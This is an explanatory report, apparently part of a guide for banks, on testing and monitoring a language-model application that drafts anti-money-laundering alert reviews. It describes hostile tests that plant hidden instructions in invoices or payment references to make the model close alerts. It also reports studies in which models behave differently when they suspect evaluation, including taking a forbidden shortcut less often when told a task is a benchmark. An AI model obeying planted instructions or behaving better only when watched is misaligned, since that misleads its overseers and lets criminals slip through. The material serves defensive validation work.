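Extra runs reduce only the second part. If the test includes no alerts about shell companies, running it a hundred times won't show how the model handles them.

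In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both parts by giving 16 models 99 programming problems and running each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed or failed all five runs on 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74. By the formula used for customers above, the bank's 3,000 drafts would count as 3,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.74), or about 755 independent cases. The range for material errors would be 1.2% to 3.3%, hardly better than with one run. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the range by only 14%.

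The same problem affects published rankings. When Zhou and colleagues calculated the ranges correctly, they couldn't tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models. If a bank is choosing between the second and third models on a list, the two may be equally good.

Writing code is a different task from reviewing alerts, and the correlation also depends on the model's settings, so the bank can estimate the correlation for its own use by running some cases two or three times. The repeats can also help explain the errors. If the 60 faulty drafts come from 12 cases that the model got wrong every time, the cause is probably something consistent, such as an instruction that confuses two kinds of account, and the bank may be able to fix it. If they come from 60 cases that the model got wrong once each, the errors are closer to random, and the bank could have the application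 write two drafts and warn the investigator when they disagree.

Whether repeat runs are worth the money depends largely on who grades them. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs from the cost of a new case and the cost of another run. For the typical variation in their data, the best number is about 0.53 × √(cost of a new case / cost of another run). If a new labelled case costs the bank $40 and an expert charges $10 to grade each draft, the bank should use about one run. If software can grade a draft for ten cents, it should use about eleven.

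### Using another model as the grader

Banks often have a second language model grade the drafts, because it can grade thousands overnight. A plain program is cheaper and more dependable for some checks, such as whether the deposits in the file add up to the total in the draft. But it can't easily judge whether a draft's reasons support its recommendation.

A model grader makes two kinds of mistake. It passes some bad drafts and rejects some good ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a grader that passes 30% of bad drafts and rejects 10% of good ones. On the bank's 600 drafts, it would do the following:

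- It rejects 8 of the 12 bad drafts and passes 4.
- It rejects 59 of the 588 good drafts.
- It reports 67 errors, a rate of 11.2% instead of 2%.

Lee and colleagues show that this grader makes a model look worse than it is when more than 75% of its drafts are good, and better than it is when fewer are. That threshold depends on how often the grader rejects good drafts relative to how often it passes bad ones. A grader that never rejected a good draft but passed 30% of the bad ones would report 1.4%, and the bank might never notice the bad drafts it had passed.

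The bank can correct for this if experts have graded some of the same drafts:

True share of good drafts = (share passed − share of bad drafts passed) / (share of good drafts passed − share of bad drafts passed)

Here, that is (88.8% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 98%, the right answer. But the bank has to estimate the grader's error rates, and small mistakes in those estimates matter a great deal when most drafts are good. If the bank believed that the grader passed 89% of good drafts instead of 90%, it would calculate the share of bad drafts as 0.3% instead of the true 2%. If it believed 92%, it would get 5.2%. Even if the bank estimated the grader's pass rate from 1,000 good drafts graded by experts, the corrected rate would be uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Having experts grade all 600 drafts would give a more precise answer with less work.

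Because this grader is so inaccurate, the bank should have experts grade the main test and use the grader to sort larger batches of drafts. Experts would then read every draft it rejects and a random sample of those it passes. A much more accurate grader could do more of the grading.

The bank needs both good and bad drafts to calibrate a grader, but 200 ordinary drafts would contain only about four bad ones. It can insert errors into good drafts, although a grader may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten drafts of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. They assume that experts agree or have a set way to resolve disputes, so the bank has to deal with its 60 disputed cases before it calibrates the grader.

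The grader's instructions are another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt wording as a separate source of variation in scores, alongside the cases and the model. The bank can check for this by rewording the grader's instructions in several ways while keeping the grading rules and answer format the same. If the error rate moves from 2% to 6%, it depends mostly on the wording.

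### Testing with the investigator in place

So far the bank has tested drafts, but the investigators' decisions are what matter. Like the loan officers who use the policy assistant, investigators will miss some of the model's errors.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect in a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Experience gave only partial protection. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced. Their task resembles reviewing alert files in that people look through many harmless cases for a few serious ones.

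The bank can run a similar test on old alerts. It splits 40 investigators at random into two groups of 20 and gives each person 50 alerts. One group sees the model's drafts, including five per person that wrongly recommend closing the alert. The other group works on the same alerts without drafts. Suppose the results on the alerts with wrong drafts are as follows:

| | Decisions | Wrongly closed |
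|---|---|---|
| With a wrong draft | 100 | 35 |
| Without a draft | 100 | 10 |

If 1% of the model's drafts wrongly recommended closing an alert, the bank would get 4,000 wrong drafts a year. Investigators would accept about 1,400 of them, but they would have closed 400 of those alerts without the drafts, so the drafts would cause about 1,000 extra mistakes. Good drafts may also prevent mistakes, such as by pointing out a payment that an investigator would have missed. The bank should therefore compare the two groups' decisions on all 50 alerts.

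The acceptance rate in daily work is probably higher than the 35% found in the test, because people check less when they rarely find errors. One draft in ten was wrong in the test, against one in a hundred in daily work. Investigators also know they are being tested. Workload also matters. Morrison Foerster lists operating volume among the factors that may affect how closely people need to be involved under the OCC's November framework. If investigators now handle ten alerts a day and managers expect 30 once the drafts arrive, the test should run at 30.

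If investigators accept too many bad drafts, the bank can require them to record their own view before seeing the draft, or to open the payments the draft cites before approving it. Both steps use up some of the time the drafts were meant to save.

### Testing for hidden instructions

A criminal could try to make the model close the alert by hiding instructions in a payment reference, an invoice or a letter that ends up in the file. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes Singapore's draft guidelines for testing applications, which cover four risks: vulnerability to attack, invented content, undesirable content and disclosure of data.

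For the 100 hostile cases, the validator takes old alerts that both investigators escalated and plants a passage in a copy of each. The passages should vary in wording and appear in each kind of document the application reads. The validator runs both versions several times, because a recommendation may also change by chance. If the model recommends closing seven of the altered alerts but none of the originals, the planted text is the likely cause. The validator also checks the log for attempts to look up other customers.

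Seven successes in 100 would be a serious failure, since a criminal who finds wording that works can use it again. Even if no attacks succeeded, the bank couldn't apply the rule of three, because these attacks aren't a random sample of what criminals will try. The bank therefore also needs protection that doesn't depend on the model. It can limit what the application can do, and send any file with suspicious text to an investigator without a draft.

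### Making the decision

The application has met its limit for material errors, but 600 cases were too few to test the limit for severe ones. The bank can easily get the rest of the evidence by running the application in the background for a week. Investigators decide real alerts without seeing the application's drafts, and the bank then compares their decisions with the drafts. At 400,000 alerts a year, it will have 6,000 cases within six days.

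Experts can look for severe errors without reading all 6,000 drafts. A severe error is a recommendation to close an alert despite clear evidence of a crime, so they can start with alerts that the investigator escalated but the model recommended closing. If investigators escalate 900 alerts and the model recommends closing one in ten of them, the experts start with 90. They should also review a random sample of alerts that the investigator closed and the model recommended closing, in case both made the same error.

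If the experts find no severe errors, the bank might approve the application for ordinary alerts, with the forbidden uses blocked and investigators recording their own view first on a random tenth of cases. If the experts find three severe errors, the observed rate is around 0.05%, and the true rate could be nearly three times that. The bank should find the cause before launch. If all three files turn out to be in a language the model reads badly, the bank can exclude files in that language and test again.

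### Published test exercises

Few institutions have published tests of this kind, and those that have describe their methods more fully than their results.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot is the largest exercise. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, launched it in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations that had built generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation says the applications had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. Twelve of the 17 had a person in the loop. Participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks. Most built test cases for the specific use and graded results mainly with human reviewers and model graders.

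One of the pilot's tests closely resembles the alert example. Tookitaki sells anti-money-laundering software that includes FinMate, an assistant that summarises alerts and answers investigators' questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro checked it with 400 summaries and 300 questions:

- 200 summaries were in English, spread across alerts involving few, several or many people.
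- 100 were in Mandarin.
- 100 used damaged data, such as missing fields, typing errors and negative ages.
- Some questions tried to misuse the assistant, for example by asking for another customer's details or for tips on closing alerts automatically.

Resaro compared the facts in each answer with the known facts and measured precision and recall. It spent about 120 hours on the work, and Tookitaki spent about 30. Computing cost less than 300 Singapore dollars. Because the answers had no fixed structure, the testers had to write their own programs to extract the facts. A bank can avoid much of this programming by making the model fill in set fields for amounts, dates and names.

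Tookitaki had no client data to offer, so all the data was invented. The foundation published no scores. The damaged files are the part of the test most worth copying, because a model is more likely to fill gaps with guesses when records are bad, and a random sample of 600 of a bank's real alerts may contain few bad records.

Standard Chartered also took part, with an application that drafts relationship managers' emails to wealthy clients. AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) explains that the bank supplied 20 invented customer profiles with two draft emails each, and created more cases with the tester, PwC. A model grader looked for invented or contradictory statements and checked each email against a list of requirements. Experts graded some of the same emails so that PwC could compare the results. The bank spent about 100 hours and PwC about 520. They kept the findings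 confidential.

PwC took its list of requirements from the application's own instructions, so the test would omit any rule that the bank had forgotten to include in them. It also measured consistency by how similar repeated drafts were in content, but two emails can score as almost identical on such a measure even if one predicts that shares will rise and the other that they will fall.

In the UK, the FCA's AI Live Testing lets firms try AI services in real conditions with the regulator's support. Ed Towers, who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, names Advai as the programme's technical partner. The first group began in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second started in April 2026 and finishes by the end of the year. Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* lists money-laundering detection among the second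 group's uses. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, already gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from Live Testing. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that the examples cover the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to have evidence ready. A dated test file like the one in the alert example would be a good start.

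None of these exercises has yet given a bank an error rate to compare with its own. The participants volunteered, and the testing firms hope to sell more tests, so even published scores might have overstated how well the applications perform. Banks can still use the test designs and the estimates of staff time.

### How such tests go wrong

A precise test result can still mislead the bank. For example, a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better in the test than in daily use. This is harder to spot than most other faults, which leave traces that a reviewer can look for.

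| What went wrong | Sign |
|---|---|
| Investigators' notes or outcomes stayed in the test files | The model does much better on old alerts than on alerts opened this week |
| Staff adjusted the instructions after seeing the test cases | Errors rise on a fresh sample from the same months |
| The test files were tidier than real ones | Live errors cluster in files with blank fields or poor scans |
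| The experts' labels were wrong | On a second look, experts side with the model on many of its supposed errors |
| The grader makes the same mistakes as the model | Experts find one kind of error again and again in drafts that the grader passed |
| Someone reran the bad cases and kept the better drafts | The application's log shows more runs than the validation report |
| The bank picked its limit after seeing the result | The limit is just above the result, and no earlier record mentions it |
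| The bank launched something other than what it tested | The instructions or version numbers in the live log don't match those in the test log |

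## Keeping an approval valid after launch

Suppose the bank approves its alert application in January, after experts found 12 material errors in 600 test drafts and no severe ones during the week in which the application ran in the background. By June the approval may no longer be valid. The model may behave differently in daily use than it did in the test, or the vendor may have changed it, and investigators would see the same screen in either case.

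### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on vast amounts of public text, which can include published test questions and their answers, so a model may score well partly from memory. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing about 1,200 new problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. A model's advertised score on an anti-money-laundering exam may also come partly from memory if past papers are online.

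The bank's own alerts are confidential, so the model can't have learned them from web data. But the bank sends them to the vendor every time it runs the test, so the contract should forbid the vendor from training on them.

The model's training data may also include the outcome of a case. Suppose an alert from March 2025 concerns an importer whose owner pleaded guilty to money laundering a year later. If the training data includes news of the plea, the model may recommend escalation based on information no investigator had in March 2025. The bank can avoid this by testing on alerts opened after the model's training cutoff, which developers usually publish.

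### Models that recognise a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often in an invented situation where it could cheat or exceed its permissions. In 96% of the runs of one such evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

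The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, whether or not it then acted differently. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, a judge linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

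Researchers can measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task.

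*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) studied six models working as agents. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real work, whereas the usual worry is that models do better when tested. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was measuring had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

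These findings are only a weak reason to doubt the bank's 2% error rate on routine alerts. The test files are copies of real ones, so they contain few clues that they are part of a test. The model is also more likely to get a cash deposit total wrong by misreading the file than as part of a strategy. The findings matter more for the bank's 100 hostile cases, and for any test of whether an agent stays within its permissions, because those files contain invented material and resemble the tests developers use. Even if the model ignores every planted instruction in the test, the bank should keep its limits on what the application can do.

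The bank can also remove clues that a test is under way. It should use the same instructions, data feed and file names as in daily work, and it should never include the test's purpose in the model's input.

### Making the test resemble daily work

Replaying real cases seems to predict a model's behaviour better than testing it on deliberately difficult ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took OpenAI users' conversations with one model and had the next model write the reply. They compared the faults in those replies with the faults in real use after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. For faults that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. On the types of fault where the two methods could be compared, the replay was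 right 92% of the time, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time. The models also classed conversations as likely tests about as rarely in the replay as in real use.

In the method's one large failure, the replay predicted 1.7 cases of one type of fault per 100,000 replies, but real use produced 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real service, such as the tools the model could use. A bank could make the same mistake if it tests its alert application on exported files while the live version looks up payments in a database. Williams and colleagues also suggest that the most recent conversations may predict better than a long history, so the bank should replace some of its 600 alerts every year.

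Running the application beside the existing process, as the bank did for a week before launch, is closer to real use than the test because the files are live. After launch, the bank can measure the error rate in real use by having experts grade a random sample of live drafts by the rules they used in the test. If the live error rate is higher than the test error rate from the first week, and the bank launched the same version it tested, the test was probably too easy.

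Developers also combine these methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rest mainly on staged launches, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, and that testing before launch is necessary but should play a smaller part. That argument concerns models that might escape human control, but it applies equally well to a bank that can afford to label only 600 cases.

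### How a language model changes

Credit scoring models change slowly and openly. FICO released version 8 of its score in 2009 and version 10 in 2020, and many lenders still use version 8. The car lender can stay on its validated version for years and take its time testing the next one.

Developers replace language models much faster. On 13 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would retire two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and it shut them down that October, when the newer one was about a year old. Its documentation at the time promised customers at least 60 days' notice. A bank can revalidate within that time if it has saved its labelled cases. Running them takes an afternoon, grading the drafts takes a week or two, and running the new version in the background takes another week. If the bank has to label 600 new cases first, that alone would take two full-time investigators seven and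 a half weeks.

A new version can break an application without being a worse model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which a person could have deleted in seconds. The bank's application uses software to read amounts and dates from the draft, so a new date format could cause as much trouble.

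#### A fault that the version number did not show

Faults in the vendor's servers can also make answers worse while the model and its version number stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults that had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

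Anthropic said its own tests missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about, so the customers had the best evidence of the decline.

If a bank had run its 600 cases in mid-August, about five would have gone to the wrong servers, too few for the bank to notice. A SOC 2 auditor might also have found nothing, because Anthropic could have approved and logged every change that caused the faults.

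#### Detecting changes from outside

A customer can detect some changes to a model from its outputs alone. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared text from a commercial service with text from a copy of the model known to be genuine. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test detected a typical alteration, such as compressing the model to save computing power, about 77% of the time. They also checked 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced text that differed statistically from that of Meta's own version.

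A bank has no copy of a closed model to compare against, but it can use saved replies instead. On the day of approval, the bank sends 50 harmless prompts ten times each and saves the 500 replies. Every month, it repeats this and compares the new replies with the saved ones. The test can detect a change in the model but not whether its drafts have become worse, so a detected change is a reason to grade the drafts, not to reject the model.

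### Testing an update on the same 600 alerts

In June the vendor announces a new version, and the bank runs its 600 alerts through it. Both versions have now processed the same alerts, so the bank can compare their results case by case.

| | New version passes | New version has a material error |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 568 | 20 |
| Old version had a material error | 8 | 4 |

Twenty alerts newly fail and eight newly pass, so errors rise from 12 to 12 + 20 − 8 = 24.

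The 572 alerts with the same result under both versions don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 28 would be as likely to change for the worse as for the better. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, would then be 3.6%, which is the p-value from an exact McNemar test. So the new version is probably worse. The error rate has risen by 2 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 3.7. At 400,000 alerts a year, that means about 8,000 more drafts with a material error, though the true number could be anywhere from 1,000 to 15,000.

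The bank should also check the new version against the limit it set before the original test. The new version made 24 errors in 600 drafts, a rate of 4.0% with a range of 2.7% to 5.9%. It fails because the top of the range had to be below 4%.

These two checks can disagree. If only 14 alerts had newly failed and eight had newly passed, the p-value would be 0.29, and a vendor could fairly argue that nobody had shown the update to be worse. But 18 errors would give a range of 1.9% to 4.7%, and the upper end is still over the limit. The bank approved the application because the evidence showed that it met the limit, so it should require the same evidence for the update.

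Before blaming the vendor, the bank should rerun the old version in the same week as the new one and have experts grade both sets of outputs without knowing which version produced them. If the old version now makes 24 errors too, the graders may have become stricter or the data feed may have changed. The bank should also check whether the 20 new failures come from only a few customers, which would weaken the evidence.

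Reading the new failures often helps more than further statistics. For example, 15 of the 20 drafts might leave out foreign payments because the new version follows the bank's instruction to "be brief" more strictly. The bank can reword the instruction, but it should test the new wording on fresh alerts. It should read the new failures even if the total hasn't changed, because ten new errors and ten corrected ones would leave the total at 12, and one of the new errors might be severe.

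The vendor's change log may be in perfect order throughout, and the new version might be better for most of its customers.

### What version pinning can prevent

A bank pins a model version by using its full dated name in every request, instead of a general name that the vendor points at its latest model. Pinning takes almost no effort and should be the default, but it prevents only some changes.

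| Change | Does pinning prevent it? | How the bank can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor points the general name at a new model | Yes | Version number in the log |
| The vendor retires the version | No | The vendor's notice |
| The vendor changes a safety filter around the model | Not usually | More refusals or blank drafts |
| The vendor's servers develop a fault | No | Fixed cases and live samples |
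| The bank changes its instructions, data feed or documents | No | The bank's own change log |
| Criminals change their methods | No | Live samples and later investigations |

If the bank buys the alert software from a vendor, the vendor chooses the language model inside it. The bank then needs the contract to say who controls the model version, and it needs notice of changes to both the model and the software.

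Banks can also keep a pinned version for too long. A bank that skips three updates and is then forced off its old version must deal with all the differences at once. If it tests each new version when it appears, even without adopting it, it will have a replacement it already knows.

### A monitoring plan

Under the OCC's November framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, a bank may set its measures, thresholds and escalation according to the consequences of an error, the system's autonomy, how much its results normally vary and how fast it changes. For the alert application, a plan might look like this:

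| Check | How often | Investigate if | Stop the drafts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fixed cases, checked by a program | Daily | More fail than on any day in the past month | A quarter or more fail |
| 600 fixed cases, graded by experts | Every quarter and before any announced change | New failures clearly outnumber new passes | The error rate no longer meets its limit |
| 100 random live drafts, graded by experts | Weekly | Four weeks contain 14 or more material errors, or one severe error | Four weeks contain two severe errors |
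| Drafts that investigators reject | Weekly | The share rises or falls by a third | The rejected drafts reveal a severe error that keeps recurring |
| Complaints and police requests | As they arrive | One concerns an alert closed on the model's advice | Several involve the same error |

The bank should calculate how often each trigger would go off by chance. If the material error rate is still 2%, a four-week sample of 400 live drafts has only about a 3% chance of containing 14 or more errors. If the rate has doubled to 4%, the chance is about 70%. Severe errors are too rare to monitor precisely. A single one justifies a closer look, but even if the severe error rate is at the bank's limit of 0.05%, the sample has an 18% chance of containing at least one. The chance of two or more is less than 2%.

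The daily cases are meant to detect faults on the vendor's servers. In the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 fault, about eight of 50 requests would have gone to the wrong servers. The bank should spread the 50 cases over the day, because running them all at once would usually miss a fault that lasts an hour.

The share of drafts that investigators reject is harder to interpret, because a fall may mean that the drafts are better or that investigators have stopped checking. The bank can distinguish the two by comparing this share with the disagreement rate on the random tenth of alerts where investigators record their own view before seeing the draft. If they disagree with the draft on 12% of those alerts but reject only 4% of drafts elsewhere, they are probably accepting many drafts they would have disagreed with had they assessed the alerts themselves.

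Complaints are useful for monitoring the car lender's policy assistant, because a borrower will object if an officer promises a loan and the bank then refuses it. Nobody complains when a bank closes a money-laundering alert, so the nearest equivalent is a police request about a customer whose alert the bank closed months earlier. When the bank receives such a request, it should check whether the model recommended closing the alert.

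Some firms use a second language model to monitor the first by reading its written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn that many of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For alerts, the bank can compare the draft with the payments in the file, a check that doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning.

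#### Who may stop the application

The plan needs a named person on every shift who can turn off the drafts without asking the vendor, the project's sponsor or a committee. Under the OCC's framework, a person overseeing a system in use has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". Practical ability means having access to a switch that someone has tested. Restarting should be harder than stopping. The supervisor on duty might stop the drafts after one alarming case, but only the validator should approve a restart, after seeing what went wrong.

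Supervisors will hesitate to stop the application if they expect to be blamed for a false alarm. The bank should therefore decide in advance to accept several unnecessary stops a year and budget for them.

### Leaving a vendor

The bank can easily stop using the drafts only if its investigators can do the work without them. It gets about 1,600 alerts per working day. Without drafts, each investigator handles ten a day, so the bank needs 160 investigators. If the drafts let each person handle 30, about 54 are enough, and within a year or two the bank will probably have moved the others to different jobs. If it has kept 60 when the model fails, they can handle only 600 alerts a day, and the backlog grows by 1,000 a day, reaching 10,000 after ten working days.

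The bank can test its fallback by turning off the drafts for one day each quarter and recording how many alerts investigators clear. It may decide to keep more staff, train people in other departments to help, or agree in advance which alerts can wait. New investigators who have never worked without drafts need this practice most.

A second vendor's model is a quicker substitute, provided the bank has tested it on the same 600 alerts. Instructions that suit one model may work badly with another, so the bank needs a separate set for each. The bank could also send 5% of live alerts, or 80 a day, through the second model all year to keep the connection working and have a current error rate.

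The digital bank Nubank has shown that such a replacement is possible. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps the bank's customers in Brazil with their cards. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Nubank tested 29 possible configurations in more than 16,000 conversations with simulated customers. The best one used Qwen3.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. Nubank then tried it on some real customers while others kept the old version. With the new version, the share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a person was nearly 9 percentage points higher, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

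Neither measure shows how often the assistant told customers something false. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes the simulator. The simulation replaced Nubank's internal systems with invented answers, so it couldn't reveal faults in those systems. But the order of the steps is worth copying, screening many candidates in simulation before exposing a few customers to the best one.

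A bank can fully pin a model only by running an open-weight one on its own machines, because the developer then can't alter or withdraw the copy. The bank has to keep the servers running, fix security problems and find faults in how it serves the model. The best open-weight models tend to be somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, though that may not matter for summarising an alert.

### When many banks use the same models

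When a shared supplier fails, many firms can lose service at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud disrupted services at Lloyds Banking Group in the UK and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in the United States, among many others. A bank whose main and backup language models both ran in that cloud could have lost both.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A second vendor therefore protects a bank better against outages than against model errors.

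A model's blind spots matter more in detecting money laundering than in most tasks. If a widely used model tends to overlook payments split among several gift card companies, criminals who discover this at one bank can exploit it at every bank with the same model. No single bank can prevent this, but each can have investigators review some alerts without the model, such as a random 2%, and share what they find with other banks where the law allows.

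The bank should also look for the same dependence among its own systems. Its alert software, policy assistant and customer chat may come from three vendors that all use one developer's model. An inventory that lists only the vendors would not show this. Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC's framework, a bank's internal reports may cover concentrations, among other subjects.

### What examiners asked in 2026

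US examiners began asking about several of these arrangements before the OCC published its framework. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report of 12 June, describes detailed questions from the OCC and the Federal Reserve during routine examinations. The agencies asked whether a bank could shut down an AI system, what it would do if the system failed, and whether the system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits. They also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's standards. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who said the questions were meant only to help supervisors understand how banks use AI.

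By October the questions had widened. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported, again citing unnamed people, that three top US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models. Examiners wanted to know whether banks used technology developed in China, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

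The question about Chinese technology affects which fallback model a bank chooses. Qwen, the model Nubank chose, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. A US bank could run Qwen on its own servers without sending any data to China, but the bank should expect to explain the choice and show how it tested the model.

A bank can answer questions about shutdown with a record of its last drill, showing who turned off the drafts, how long it took, how many alerts piled up, and when investigators had cleared them. It needs a list of every company between its own staff and the model to answer questions about subcontractors. If the list ends with the software vendor, the bank doesn't yet know whose model it is using.
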